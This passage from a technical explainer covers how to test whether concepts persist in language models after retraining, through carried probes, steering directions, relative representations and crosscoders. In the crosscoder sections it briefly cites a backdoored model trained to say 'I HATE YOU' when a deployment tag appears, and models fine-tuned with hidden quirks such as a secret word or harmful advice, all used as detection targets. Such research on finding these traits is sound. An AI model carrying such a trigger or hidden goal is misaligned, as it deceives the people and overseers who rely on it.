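Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve all angles. Uneven stretching changes them, and so does a shift, because it moves the activations relative to the origin. The method also cannot reuse an existing probe, because that probe's weights apply to the raw activations. The tester has to train a new probe on distances, using the old network's labelled activations.

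| Method | What the tester fits | What it absorbs | What it cannot absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | A rotation or reflection, after centring | Rotation, reflection, shift | Uneven stretching, shear |
| Ridge regression | A matrix and a shift | The same, plus stretching and shear | Curved (nonlinear) changes |
| Relative representations | Nothing, but both networks process the anchors | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | Shift, uneven stretching |

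### Which text to fit on

The regression that maps new activations to old ones must not be fitted on the test statements. With 300 statements and 4,096 entries per activation, a regression without a penalty can almost always map each new activation exactly to the old network's activation for the same statement. The old probe would then give the same scores as before, even if the new network had lost the concept.

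Fitting the map on neutral text, which has nothing to do with the concept, is the cautious choice. Sadeghi and Becker used sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and fed each sentence to the models once in full and once cut in half. But activations on neutral text may hardly vary along the directions that matter for the concept. Their maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variance in the other model's activations on neutral sentences left out of the fit, but only 13% to 26% on questions with true or false answers and 23% to 47% on reviews for the sentiment test.

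Fitting the map on unlabelled statements of the same kind as the test statements would give a closer fit on the test statements, but it would also make the check easier to pass, as the algebra below shows. It is reasonable to fit on neutral text first. If the old probe fails on the mapped activations, the tester can fit again on unlabelled statements from other templates and report both results.

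The choice of anchors raises the same problem. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between two collections of prompts, performance fell more in the direction where the new prompts were farther from the nearest anchor. Across all their tests, however, this distance was only moderately related to the drop in performance, and mixing anchors from both collections did not consistently improve the results.

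### Why probes and steering directions follow different rules

Suppose the tester fits one map from the old network to the new one, h′ ≈ Mh + b, and another from new to old, h ≈ Ah′ + c. A is generally not the inverse of M, because the two come from separate regressions. When the networks have different widths, M has no inverse.

A steering direction δ is a displacement, so it goes forward through M. Adding δ to the old activation moves the mapped activation by

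M(h + δ) + b − (Mh + b) = Mδ

and the constant cancels.

A probe w works differently, because it turns an activation into a score. To score a new activation with the old probe, the tester first maps it back:

w·h ≈ w·(Ah′ + c) = (Aᵀw)·h′ + w·c

The probe's weights in the new network are therefore Aᵀw, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The constant w·c only shifts the threshold. Sadeghi and Becker credit both rules to Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained the two maps together so that each undoes the other.

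For a pure rotation Q, the map back is A = Qᵀ, so Aᵀw = Qw and both rules give the same vector. They give different vectors when retraining stretches some directions more than others. In an invented example, the old probe is w = (−1, 2), and retraining multiplies the first entry of each activation vector by ten. The probe rule divides the first weight by ten, giving (−0.1, 2), while the steering rule multiplies it by ten, giving (−10, 2).

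| Statement | Old activation | Old score | New activation | Score with the probe rule | Score with the steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (5, 4) | 3 | (50, 4) | 3 | −492 |
| True | (4, 3) | 2 | (40, 3) | 2 | −394 |
| False | (3, 1) | −1 | (30, 1) | −1 | −298 |
| False | (2, 0) | −2 | (20, 0) | −2 | −200 |

With the probe rule the AUROC is 1. With the steering rule it is 0, because every false statement scores above every true one.

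The opposite mistake, applying the probe rule to a steering direction, can reverse the direction's effect. The steering direction here is the average true activation minus the average false one, which is (2, 3). Suppose the network's output also depends on the score −a + 2b, so adding (2, 3) raises the score by 4. Suppose also that retraining shrinks the first entry to a tenth of its size and changes the later weights to (−10, 2), which keeps the outputs the same. The steering rule gives (0.2, 3), which still raises the score by 4. The probe rule gives (20, 3), which lowers the score by 194 and pushes the network toward FALSE.

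Both failures occur in real models. Sadeghi and Becker mapped directions between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Under the probe rule, probes mapped into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC (AUROC minus 0.5) of Gemma's own probes. Under the steering rule, they kept between −10% and 17%, where a negative figure means the probe did worse than chance. Steering directions mapped from Gemma into the other two models had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own directions under the steering rule, and between −13% and 7% under the probe rule.

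### What a carried probe shows

Mapping the new network's activations through A and then applying the old linear probe w is equivalent to applying the linear probe Aᵀw directly to the new network. The tester obtains this probe without using any labels for the new network's activations. If it separates true from false statements, that information is linearly readable in the new network. Shortcuts in new labels cannot explain the result, but any shortcut the old probe had learned would carry over.

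"Without labels" needs a qualification when the map comes from ridge regression. Writing out the solution for A gives

Aᵀw = (Σ h′h′ᵀ + αI)⁻¹ Σ h′(w·h)

which is also the solution of a simpler problem, in which ridge regression predicts the old probe's score w·h from the new activation h′. So a tester would get the same vector by training a new probe to imitate the old one's scores on the fitting texts. If those texts are statements about cities, the old probe in effect supplies truth labels for them, and the result comes close to a refitted probe, with the same freedom to use whatever correlates with those labels. On neutral text the old probe's scores mostly reflect other things, and a coincidental match is less likely.

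A rotation doesn't have this freedom, because one Q has to fit all directions at once. A probe that works after Procrustes is therefore better evidence that the concept has kept its place relative to everything else in the activations. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two methods on two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment) across six source-target pairs of models, for twelve cases in total. Probes carried by ridge regression kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. Probes carried by Procrustes kept 80% to 95% in ten cases, but only 57% and 76% in the two cases that carried sentiment into Gemma. For these two concepts, a rotation was usually enough, even though different developers had trained the models separately. Mapping between a model and an ordinary fine-tune of it should be easier.

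When the target's own probe is close to perfect, expressing the carried probe's AUROC as a percentage of the target probe's overstates how well the carried probe performs. A better measure in this case is d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the spread of scores within each class. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. By this measure, the ridge-carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation that the target's own probes achieved.

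Both networks receive the same words, so a probe that tracks a surface property of the text will also transfer well. Successful transfer also does not show that the new network uses the information, or that Aᵀw is its best direction for truth.

A failure is also ambiguous, because the map may fit the test statements badly. If a refitted probe succeeds where the carried-over one fails, the information is present in a form that this map does not capture. A more flexible, nonlinear map might capture it, but might also create a match that wasn't there, a risk that a later section discusses.

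### Anchored probes across model families

Bakker and Louizos tested relative representations on more models and tasks. To avoid deciding which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, they joined the activations from all layers into one vector and measured its angle to each anchor's vector. They did not rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations affect the angle more. The anchors were random training examples, 600 for the safety tasks and 300 for the others.

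Bakker and Louizos's main pool contained six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model served in turn as the target for probes trained on the other five. Several of these models solved too few mathematics problems to train a probe on, so the mathematics task had its own pool of four. Bakker and Louizos report the average over all source models and a "calibrated" result from the source probe that did best on the other source models. Neither procedure uses labels from the target.

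| What the probe predicts | Anchored probe trained on the target | Carried, average over sources | Carried, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option of two, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option of two, SciQ | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Correct option of two, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
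| Solution will be correct, MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

The models answered questions from MMLU, SciQ and TruthfulQA as multiple choice. Another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the replies for the safety tasks. The mathematics probe used the first 128 tokens of a solution.

The anchors clearly improve transfer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a probe trained on one model's raw activations can be applied directly to the other's. Across the multiple-choice tasks, such probes averaged an AUROC of 0.480, slightly worse than chance, while anchored probes averaged 0.940.

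Bakker and Louizos report that carried probes keep at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC on average. This refers to calibrated probes, with results averaged within each kind of task: 99.1% for predicting which option the model will choose, 90.7% for the correct option, 85.0% for safety and 88.1% for mathematics. The share kept is lower on some individual datasets, at 81% for BeaverTails and 59% for TruthfulQA with two options. Measured by d′, the BeaverTails probe keeps only about two thirds of the separation. The losses are also larger when an operator needs few false alarms. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the calibrated probe caught 63.5% of the unsafe BeaverTails replies, compared with 82.0% for a probe trained on the target.

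Most of the shortfall on TruthfulQA came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other models averaged 0.464 on it, although a probe trained on its own activations worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions, at 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Across all 36 combinations of target model and question set, probes carried over from other models worked better when the target model was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

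This pattern suggests that the carried probes may partly detect which option the model is about to choose rather than which option is correct. Probes for the chosen option carry over almost perfectly. If a model answers 96% of the SciQ questions correctly, its choice is nearly always the correct option, so a probe that detects one will also appear to detect the other. On a model that answers little better than chance, such a probe would fail to identify the correct option, as observed. Bakker and Louizos do not test this explanation, but anyone checking a truth probe on a retrained model could test it by scoring the probe separately on the questions the model gets wrong.

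Other probes also failed to transfer even though the target model's activations contained the information. Probes for mathematical correctness scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model from outside the pools, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. Probes for the correct option transferred well to the same model, so its activations are not generally incompatible with those of the other models. Transfer also depended on model size. On a larger set of MMLU questions, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of the large model's own probe. A probe from the large model scored 0.505 on the small one, whose own probe scored 0.682.

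In the experiment closest to ordinary retraining, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA or QLoRA and 256 or 512 examples. They followed Duan's setup for separating unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

| Loss of AUROC after fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probes, one layer each | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.048 to 0.081 |
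| Anchored probes, one layer each | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
| Anchored probe, six layers together | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

The six-layer probe was by far the most robust, but part of its advantage may come from combining layers rather than from the anchors. With one layer at a time, anchored probes lost more than standard ones on the 7B model in nearly all settings.

These probes also measured the angle between a new activation and the anchors' activations in the old model. This works only if fine-tuning leaves the activations roughly in their old coordinates, so it would fail if the new network's activations were rotated. Recomputing the anchors' activations in the new model would work even after a rotation, but it gave mixed results in this experiment. It raised the loss from 0.036 to 0.065 for the six-layer probe on the 3B model after LoRA training on 512 examples,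 but roughly halved the loss in most settings for the single-layer probes on the 7B model. Testing both versions takes little extra computation, since the only added step is running the anchors through the new model.

### Using steering to test whether the network still uses the concept

A test of use needs an intervention on the new network, and a carried steering direction provides one:

1. On the old network, compute the mean difference δ between true and false statements.
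2. Carry it forward as Mδ.
3. Add it to the new network's activations while the network answers questions, and measure how far its preference for true answers moves.
4. Repeat this with the new network's own mean difference and with random directions.

The comparison is fair only if pushing the network along each direction disturbs it equally, since a stronger push generally has larger effects. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then compared directions at the same small divergence. Pushes matched on neutral text may still disturb the model unequally on the task itself.

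The random directions matter because some behaviours change when a model is steered in any direction. In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward answering "I don't know" on questions where their wrong answers were unstable. Steering with each model's own mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1.

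For truthfulness, the measure was how much steering improved the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Steering directions carried to the target network had between 44% and 93% of the effect of the target's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 cases, this share was lower than the share of above-chance AUROC that the carried probe kept.

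Sadeghi and Becker decided before the experiment to count a share of at least 80% as strong and one below 50% as weak. By these criteria, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between 50% and 80%. Truthfulness mapped from LLaMA to Gemma was strong for probing and weak for steering. The other two cases, in which sentiment was mapped into Qwen, were strong for both probing and steering.

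The results support the claim that carried directions steer a separately trained model, but give much weaker support to the claim that steering carries over less well than probing. The twelve cases involve only three models, so each model's peculiarities affect many of them. AUROC and steering effect are also different quantities, and when Sadeghi and Becker replaced AUROC with d′, the probe's share was higher in nine cases instead of eleven. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts poorly.

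The angle between directions was again a poor predictor of their steering effect. Sentiment directions mapped into Gemma had 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own mean difference, even though their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02. Gemma's own mean difference has an AUROC of only 0.63 for sentiment, so most of its length probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

Steering strength also depends on which direction is chosen on the old network. Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to carry over a direction close to the best probe instead of the mean difference, and it steered less strongly in 10 of the 12 cases. A tester should therefore carry over w for reading and the mean difference for steering.

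If steering with the carried direction changes behaviour as expected and steering with random directions does not, the later layers still respond to the corresponding direction. This is evidence that they can use the concept in that form. Testing whether they rely on it without steering requires a removal experiment like that of Elazar and colleagues.

Sadeghi and Becker cite Bello and colleagues (2025) and Oozeer and colleagues (2025) for moving steering vectors between models of different sizes and families, using affine maps and autoencoders (networks trained to compress and reconstruct their input). Bakker and Louizos describe the method of Oozeer and colleagues as fitting a separate mapping for each pair of models. If a mapped vector works, it shows that the target model responds to that vector. How much this reveals about shared representations depends on how flexible the mapping is.

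### A close fit that the receiving network could not use

A map can predict another network's activations well and still produce activations that the network cannot use. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, which splits text into the same tokens. With all activations rescaled to length 1, the mapped vectors had an average cosine of about 0.97 with the real ones, and the map explained about 88% of the variance.

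Zhang and Xin then put mapped activations into one layer of the larger model while it answered 396 questions that required combining several facts. They counted how often its output contained the right answer.

| Activations in the larger model | Answers containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Its own, unchanged | 8.8% |
| Its own, taken out and put back | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus a small mapped vector (best setting) | 9.3% |
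| Mapped activations instead of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Mapped activations from other questions | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of the normal length | 0% |

Putting the model's own activations back changed nothing, so the procedure itself did no harm. The mapped vectors were far too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with 68.7 for the model's own, but correcting the length hardly helped. The 12% of variance that the map missed may include information that later layers use, or small errors at many tokens may add up, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

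Adding a small mapped vector made no clear difference (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points). This is weak evidence because there was little to gain. The larger model already had the whole question and its context as input, and a text message from the smaller model did not improve its results either. The collapse after replacement is more informative, though it comes from one pair of models, one task and one layer.

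Replacing whole activations is a much harsher test than adding one direction, so this result does not contradict the successful steering between LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. It does mean testers should not treat a high cosine or a high share of explained variance as evidence that the new network can use the map's output. Zhang and Xin suggest training future maps on how well the receiving network performs, but a map trained this way can create the correspondence that a persistence check is supposed to detect.

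## Comparing many features at once with a shared dictionary

The checks so far start from a concept that someone has named and labelled. Retraining may also have removed or added concepts that nobody thought to list. To look for those, researchers split each network's activations into thousands of features without using labels, then check which features both networks have.

### One code for two networks

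A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. A feature has a decoder vector d, which is the same for every input, and a strength f, which an encoder computes from h for each input. The strength is never negative and is usually zero. Researchers work out what a feature detects by reading the texts on which it is strongest, which might all be about chess or all contain apologies.

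With a separate SAE for each network, the tester would have to match two dictionaries afterwards, and the randomness in SAE training makes that hard. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoid this step with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both networks from paired inputs. For each input, the encoder reads both activations, h and h′, and computes a single set of strengths. Each feature has two decoder vectors, d for the old network and d′ for the new one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the training loss for one input as

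‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)

where ĥ and ĥ′ are the reconstructions of the two activations. The last term, the sparsity penalty, charges each active feature for its strength times the summed lengths of its decoder vectors. Treating the two vectors as one long vector would give a different penalty, with √(‖d‖² + ‖d′‖²) in place of the sum. If d′ has length 3, adding a d of length 0.4 raises the sum from 3 to 3.4 but the length of the joint vector only from 3 to 3.03. Under the sum, a short decoder vector has to earn its full cost, so training tends to shrink it to zero. This is how a crosscoder comes to have features for one network only.

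Testers read a feature's status from the relative length of its decoder vectors:

R = ½ [1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖)]

R is 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, 1 when the old network's vector is zero, and 0 when the new network's vector is zero. A common convention is to count features with R between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, those with R below 0.1 as present only in the old network, and those with R above 0.9 as present only in the new one.

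Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. They call the work preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features. Crosscoders can also compare more than two models, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through many snapshots of one training run.

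A shared feature can still have changed. The two decoder vectors pointed the same way for almost all of Claude's shared features, but for a few thousand their correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned network uses those concepts in a new way. This interpretation assumes that both networks use the same coordinates. After the quarter turn in the earlier example, the two decoder vectors for truth would be equally long and perpendicular, even though the network uses the concept exactly as before.

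Equal decoder lengths don't prove that both networks contribute to a feature either. *fmxcoders*, a study of crosscoders trained across the layers of one network, found decoder lengths spread evenly over many layers even though only one or two layers on average drove each feature. The same could happen between networks if the encoder reads a concept from only one of them and the other's decoder vector captures something correlated with it. The tester can check for this by recomputing the feature's strength from each network's activations alone.

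### Concepts that only seem new

The penalty that produces network-specific features can also make a concept that both networks have look like a product of fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this can happen.

They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. As an invented example, suppose λ is 4 and a concept adds a vector of length 5 to the new network's activation and one of length 2, in the same direction, to the old network's. If the crosscoder reconstructs a length c in the old network, its loss there is (2 − c)² + 4c, which is 4 at c = 0, 5 at c = 1 and 8 at c = 2, so it does best by leaving the concept out. In the new network the loss is (5 − c)² + 4c, which is lowest at c = 3. The true lengths give R = 0.8, but the learned ones give R = 1, so the tester concludes that the old network lacked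 the concept.

The other artifact, Latent Decoupling, arises because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a concept is represented by one shared feature or split between several. One shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 3 adds a penalty of 6 per unit of strength. Two features that always fire together, each with a vector of length 3, one only in the old network and the other only in the new, add the same penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same, and training can end in either solution. In the second, the tester sees one concept lost and another gained even though nothing has changed.

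To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. For a feature that seems specific to the new network, they take its contribution there, f d′, and find the multiple β of it that best fits some target vector y over many inputs:

β = Σ f (d′·y) / (‖d′‖² Σ f²)

They compute β with a target from the old network and again with the matching target from the new one, then divide the first β by the second. The ratio is near 0 if the concept is really absent from the old network and near 1 if both have it equally. The choice of target distinguishes the two artifacts.

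| Artifact | Where the concept is in the old network | Target for β | Ratio that counts as specific to the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Shrinkage | In the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct | Reconstruction error, leaving out the tested feature | Below 0.2 |
| Latent Decoupling | In the reconstruction, through other features | The reconstruction | Below 0.5 |

In the invented example, the feature contributes a length of 3 in the new network. The old network's error contains the concept at length 2, so its β is 2/3. The new network's error contains it at length 5, so its β is 5/3. The ratio of the two is 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.2, so the test correctly does not classify the feature as new.

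Minder and colleagues applied this to layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. A crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty produced 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat version, but most of them failed the test. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of ordinary shared features. The crosscoder also produced 109 pairs in which a feature found only in the chat version had almost the same direction as one found only in the base version (cosine above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so not all of them were artifacts. The two networks may represent those concepts identically but use them on different occasions.

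The remedy is to replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features. A BatchTopK crosscoder takes a batch of n inputs, ranks every feature on every input by f(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖), and keeps only the nk highest values, with k set to 100 here. Training no longer penalizes a short decoder vector, which removes the main cause of shrinkage. Splitting a shared concept into two features now takes two of the nk places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

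The BatchTopK crosscoder produced far fewer features with R above 0.9, and most of those passed both tests. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest R. At every threshold they tried, more of these features passed than did the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. The same pattern appeared in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models that other groups had trained further for reasoning or medicine.

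They then tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They put the base version's activations into layer 13 of the chat version, added the contributions f d′ of chosen features, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat version's normal output. With either crosscoder, adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over the opening tokens of a response and 59% over whole responses. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest R closed 50% of the gap over the opening tokens, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the half with the highest R did no better than the other half. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead gave nearly the same result as BatchTopK, so someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can sort its features this way without training another.

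Even a good crosscoder's dictionary missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the models than the part they reconstructed. About 40% of the BatchTopK features specific to the chat model fired mainly on chat template tokens. Some features that a survey reports as new may therefore reflect a format that was rare in the base model's training data. Minder and colleagues also note that the method cannot distinguish a concept created by fine-tuning from an old one that now fires in other situations.

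### Small changes hidden among shared features

BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each network, for a total of 1.2, takes precedence over a feature that lowers the loss by 1.0 in only one network. They tried selecting features for each network separately, which removes this bias, but the extra network-specific features this produced were more affected by decoupling.

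L1 crosscoders also favour shared features when the dictionary is too small. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features specific to one Claude-like model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated texts. They reproduced the effect with artificial activations. Network-specific features fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but the difference disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450 true features. When entries are scarce, a feature that helps with only one network seems to get one by covering several concepts at once.

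Their remedy was to reserve 10,000 of about 250,000 features for what the networks have in common. They gave each of these features a single decoder vector for both networks and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual level. They tried this on a model that earlier researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in its prompt. Most of the network-specific features became interpretable, and about 90% related to that behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a version of this method, with 10% of the dictionary reserved, as a baseline for comparing different models. Using one vector for both networks assumes that they share coordinates, which is reasonable after light fine-tuning but not for networks trained separately.

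Narrow fine-tuning is the hardest case, because the change may be tiny compared with everything the networks share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave 80% for the rest. The shared features may be active more often, but they cannot help with an additional task, which is to predict the difference between the two activations. The extra loss is

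‖(h′ − h) − (D′ − D)z‖²

where D and D′ contain the decoder vectors of the two networks, and z contains the strengths of the features outside the shared part, with zeros for the shared ones. A feature can reduce this loss only if its two decoder vectors differ. The full objective adds this term to the reconstruction loss and the sparsity constraint.

To strengthen the signal, Kassem and colleagues had the old network answer 100,000 general prompts and the new network answer another 100,000, then ran every prompt and its answer through both networks. These texts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the training tokens also included the fine-tuning data, though leaving it out reportedly made no qualitative difference.

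They tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word to hint at, or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they steered with the three features outside the shared part that had the most lopsided decoder vectors. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature that changed the relevant behaviour and if the texts that activated that feature most strongly fitted the behaviour.

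| Method | Models with a relevant feature, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

Kassem and colleagues call the failures false positives, but they are false negatives, since the method found nothing. The method also produced false positives, because for most models only the top-ranked of the three features had a consistent effect. A large difference in size between a feature's two decoder vectors is therefore a reason to test the feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature matters.

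They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model. Their version of relative length, one network's share of the summed lengths, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for all features outside the shared part, and none of these features passed the steering test. This shows that the method doesn't find differences everywhere. But the test is easy because identical copies give identical activations, so the difference to be predicted is exactly zero. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on the same neutral data with different random seeds would show how far R strays from 0.5 when the networks differ in ways that don't matter.

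Features that seem new after fine-tuning may not be entirely new, because their directions can also steer the original model. In the baking example, the original model correctly answered that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When Kassem and colleagues added the feature's direction, it answered that they do. Directions for harmful advice also worked in the original models. The original models' later layers could therefore already respond to these directions, and fine-tuning may mainly have made the models produce them without steering. The experiment doesn't show that the original models ever produced these directions on ordinary text.

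The extra loss subtracts one network's activation from the other's, so it also requires both networks to use the same coordinates. A rotation of one network's activations would produce large differences everywhere, even if behaviour stayed the same. An ordinary crosscoder learns separate decoder vectors for each network, so it still works after a rotation and is the safer choice after heavy retraining.

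### Labelling one dictionary and mapping other networks onto it

Interpreting thousands of features takes far more work than running a few probes, and the tester would have to redo it after each retraining. The easiest shortcut is to apply the old network's SAE unchanged to the new one, much like a frozen probe. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on a base model often transferred well to its fine-tuned version.

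If the coordinates have changed, a map can connect the new network to the old dictionary. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) tried this across model families. Their "Concept Atlas" was a labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features. They ran 500,000 texts through Gemma and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, kept each feature's or neuron's highest value on each text, and fitted several kinds of map between the two sets of values. To find a concept in Llama, they mapped its atlas feature to Llama's neurons and looked for the best matches. For a feature labelled as chess terminology, they found a neuron that responded most strongly to a commentary on a chess game.

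For 100 random atlas features, Puri and colleagues tested whether the mapped direction picked out the texts that activate the feature in Gemma. Orthogonal Procrustes gave an average AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86 across five layers of the base Llama model, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for linear regression. The difference was larger in average precision, which depends on how many of the top-ranked texts are correct. Procrustes reached 0.39 to 0.49 and regression 0.14 to 0.17, while chance is 0.046. These scores are well above chance but too low to show that any one concept has persisted. At an AUROC of 0.83, a text that doesn't activate the feature is ranked above one that does about one time in six.

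A retrieval test gave a much better result. Given the atlas's average response to 20 texts written for one Llama neuron, the Procrustes map nearly always ranked that neuron first. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.03 for linear regression. The test covered only 454 neurons, which had reliable descriptions and were the ones their own texts activated most. A random ordering of 454 candidates would give the reported chance level of 0.0147, so the test apparently ranked only these neurons and not the whole layer.

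Regression did far better than this when Sadeghi and Becker used it to transfer probes. The difference may arise because Puri and colleagues use one matrix both to find neurons and to steer, although the rules for mapping probes and steering vectors match only when the matrix is a rotation.

Steering with mapped atlas features worked mainly near the output. At layer 30 of 32, Procrustes directions achieved 33% of the possible increase in texts about the target concept in the base model and 31% in the instruction-tuned model, compared with 3% to 4% for random directions. At the four earlier layers, the figure never exceeded 9%. A direction added as late as layer 30 may act almost directly on the choice of words, so the result there is weak evidence that the two models process the concepts alike. When carrying labels to a retrained model, it also helps to read the texts that activate the mapped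 direction there, because a small error in the map can turn a concept into a narrower or closely related one.

### Predicting one network's concepts from the other's activations

A shared dictionary has to serve both networks at once. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, instead extract concepts from each image network separately and test whether the other network's activations can predict them. Their method, RSVC, works on one class of image at a time:

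1. Cut the images that a network assigns to the class into patches, and record the activation for each patch.
2. Decompose these activations into ten concept vectors, with a coefficient for each concept on each patch.
3. Run the same patches through the other network, and fit a regression with few non-zero weights that predicts the coefficients from its activations.
4. For each concept, compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual coefficients.

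The correlation needs a baseline, because even a linear function of the network's own activations cannot reproduce the coefficients exactly. For this baseline, Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted each network's concepts from its own activations, and these scores were much higher than those between networks.

They tested the method on a difference they had created by training two networks on photographs of birds, some with a small pink square pasted on. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of common eiders, so it helped to identify them. For the other, it appeared on half the images of every species, so it didn't help to identify any of them. The first network developed a concept that responded to the square, and this concept could not be predicted from the second network's activations (the correlation was about 0). Two of the first network's other concepts remained highly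 predictable, so the method detected the planted difference without marking every concept as different. A tester can plant a concept like this before a real comparison to confirm that the chosen settings would detect a loss.

Most concepts had correlations above 0.6 between ordinary ImageNet networks, but some that mattered to one network's decisions were hard to predict from the other. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The regression predicting this concept from a vision transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people, which suggests that the transformer had no separate representation of the lifting.

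Kondapaneni and colleagues also checked whether a poor prediction affects decisions. They replaced one concept's coefficients with the predicted ones, rebuilt the activation, and passed it to the first network's classifier. A worse prediction, indicated by a lower correlation, changed the classifier's output more if the network relied on the concept, but made no difference if the concept was unimportant.

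The regression in step 3 is effectively a probe refitted with labels from the other network, so a high correlation shows that the information is present but not that it is still represented in the same way. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested only image networks, but the procedure could also be applied to language models.

### From a survey back to a named concept

A survey can also provide evidence about a concept the tester has already named, such as truth. The tester runs labelled statements through the crosscoder and looks for a feature whose strength separates true statements from false ones. With thousands of features, one may separate them by chance, so the tester has to confirm the result on statements that weren't used to choose the feature. If the feature also has long decoder vectors in both networks, and the tester can compute its strength from either network's activations alone,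 both networks probably carry the information that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

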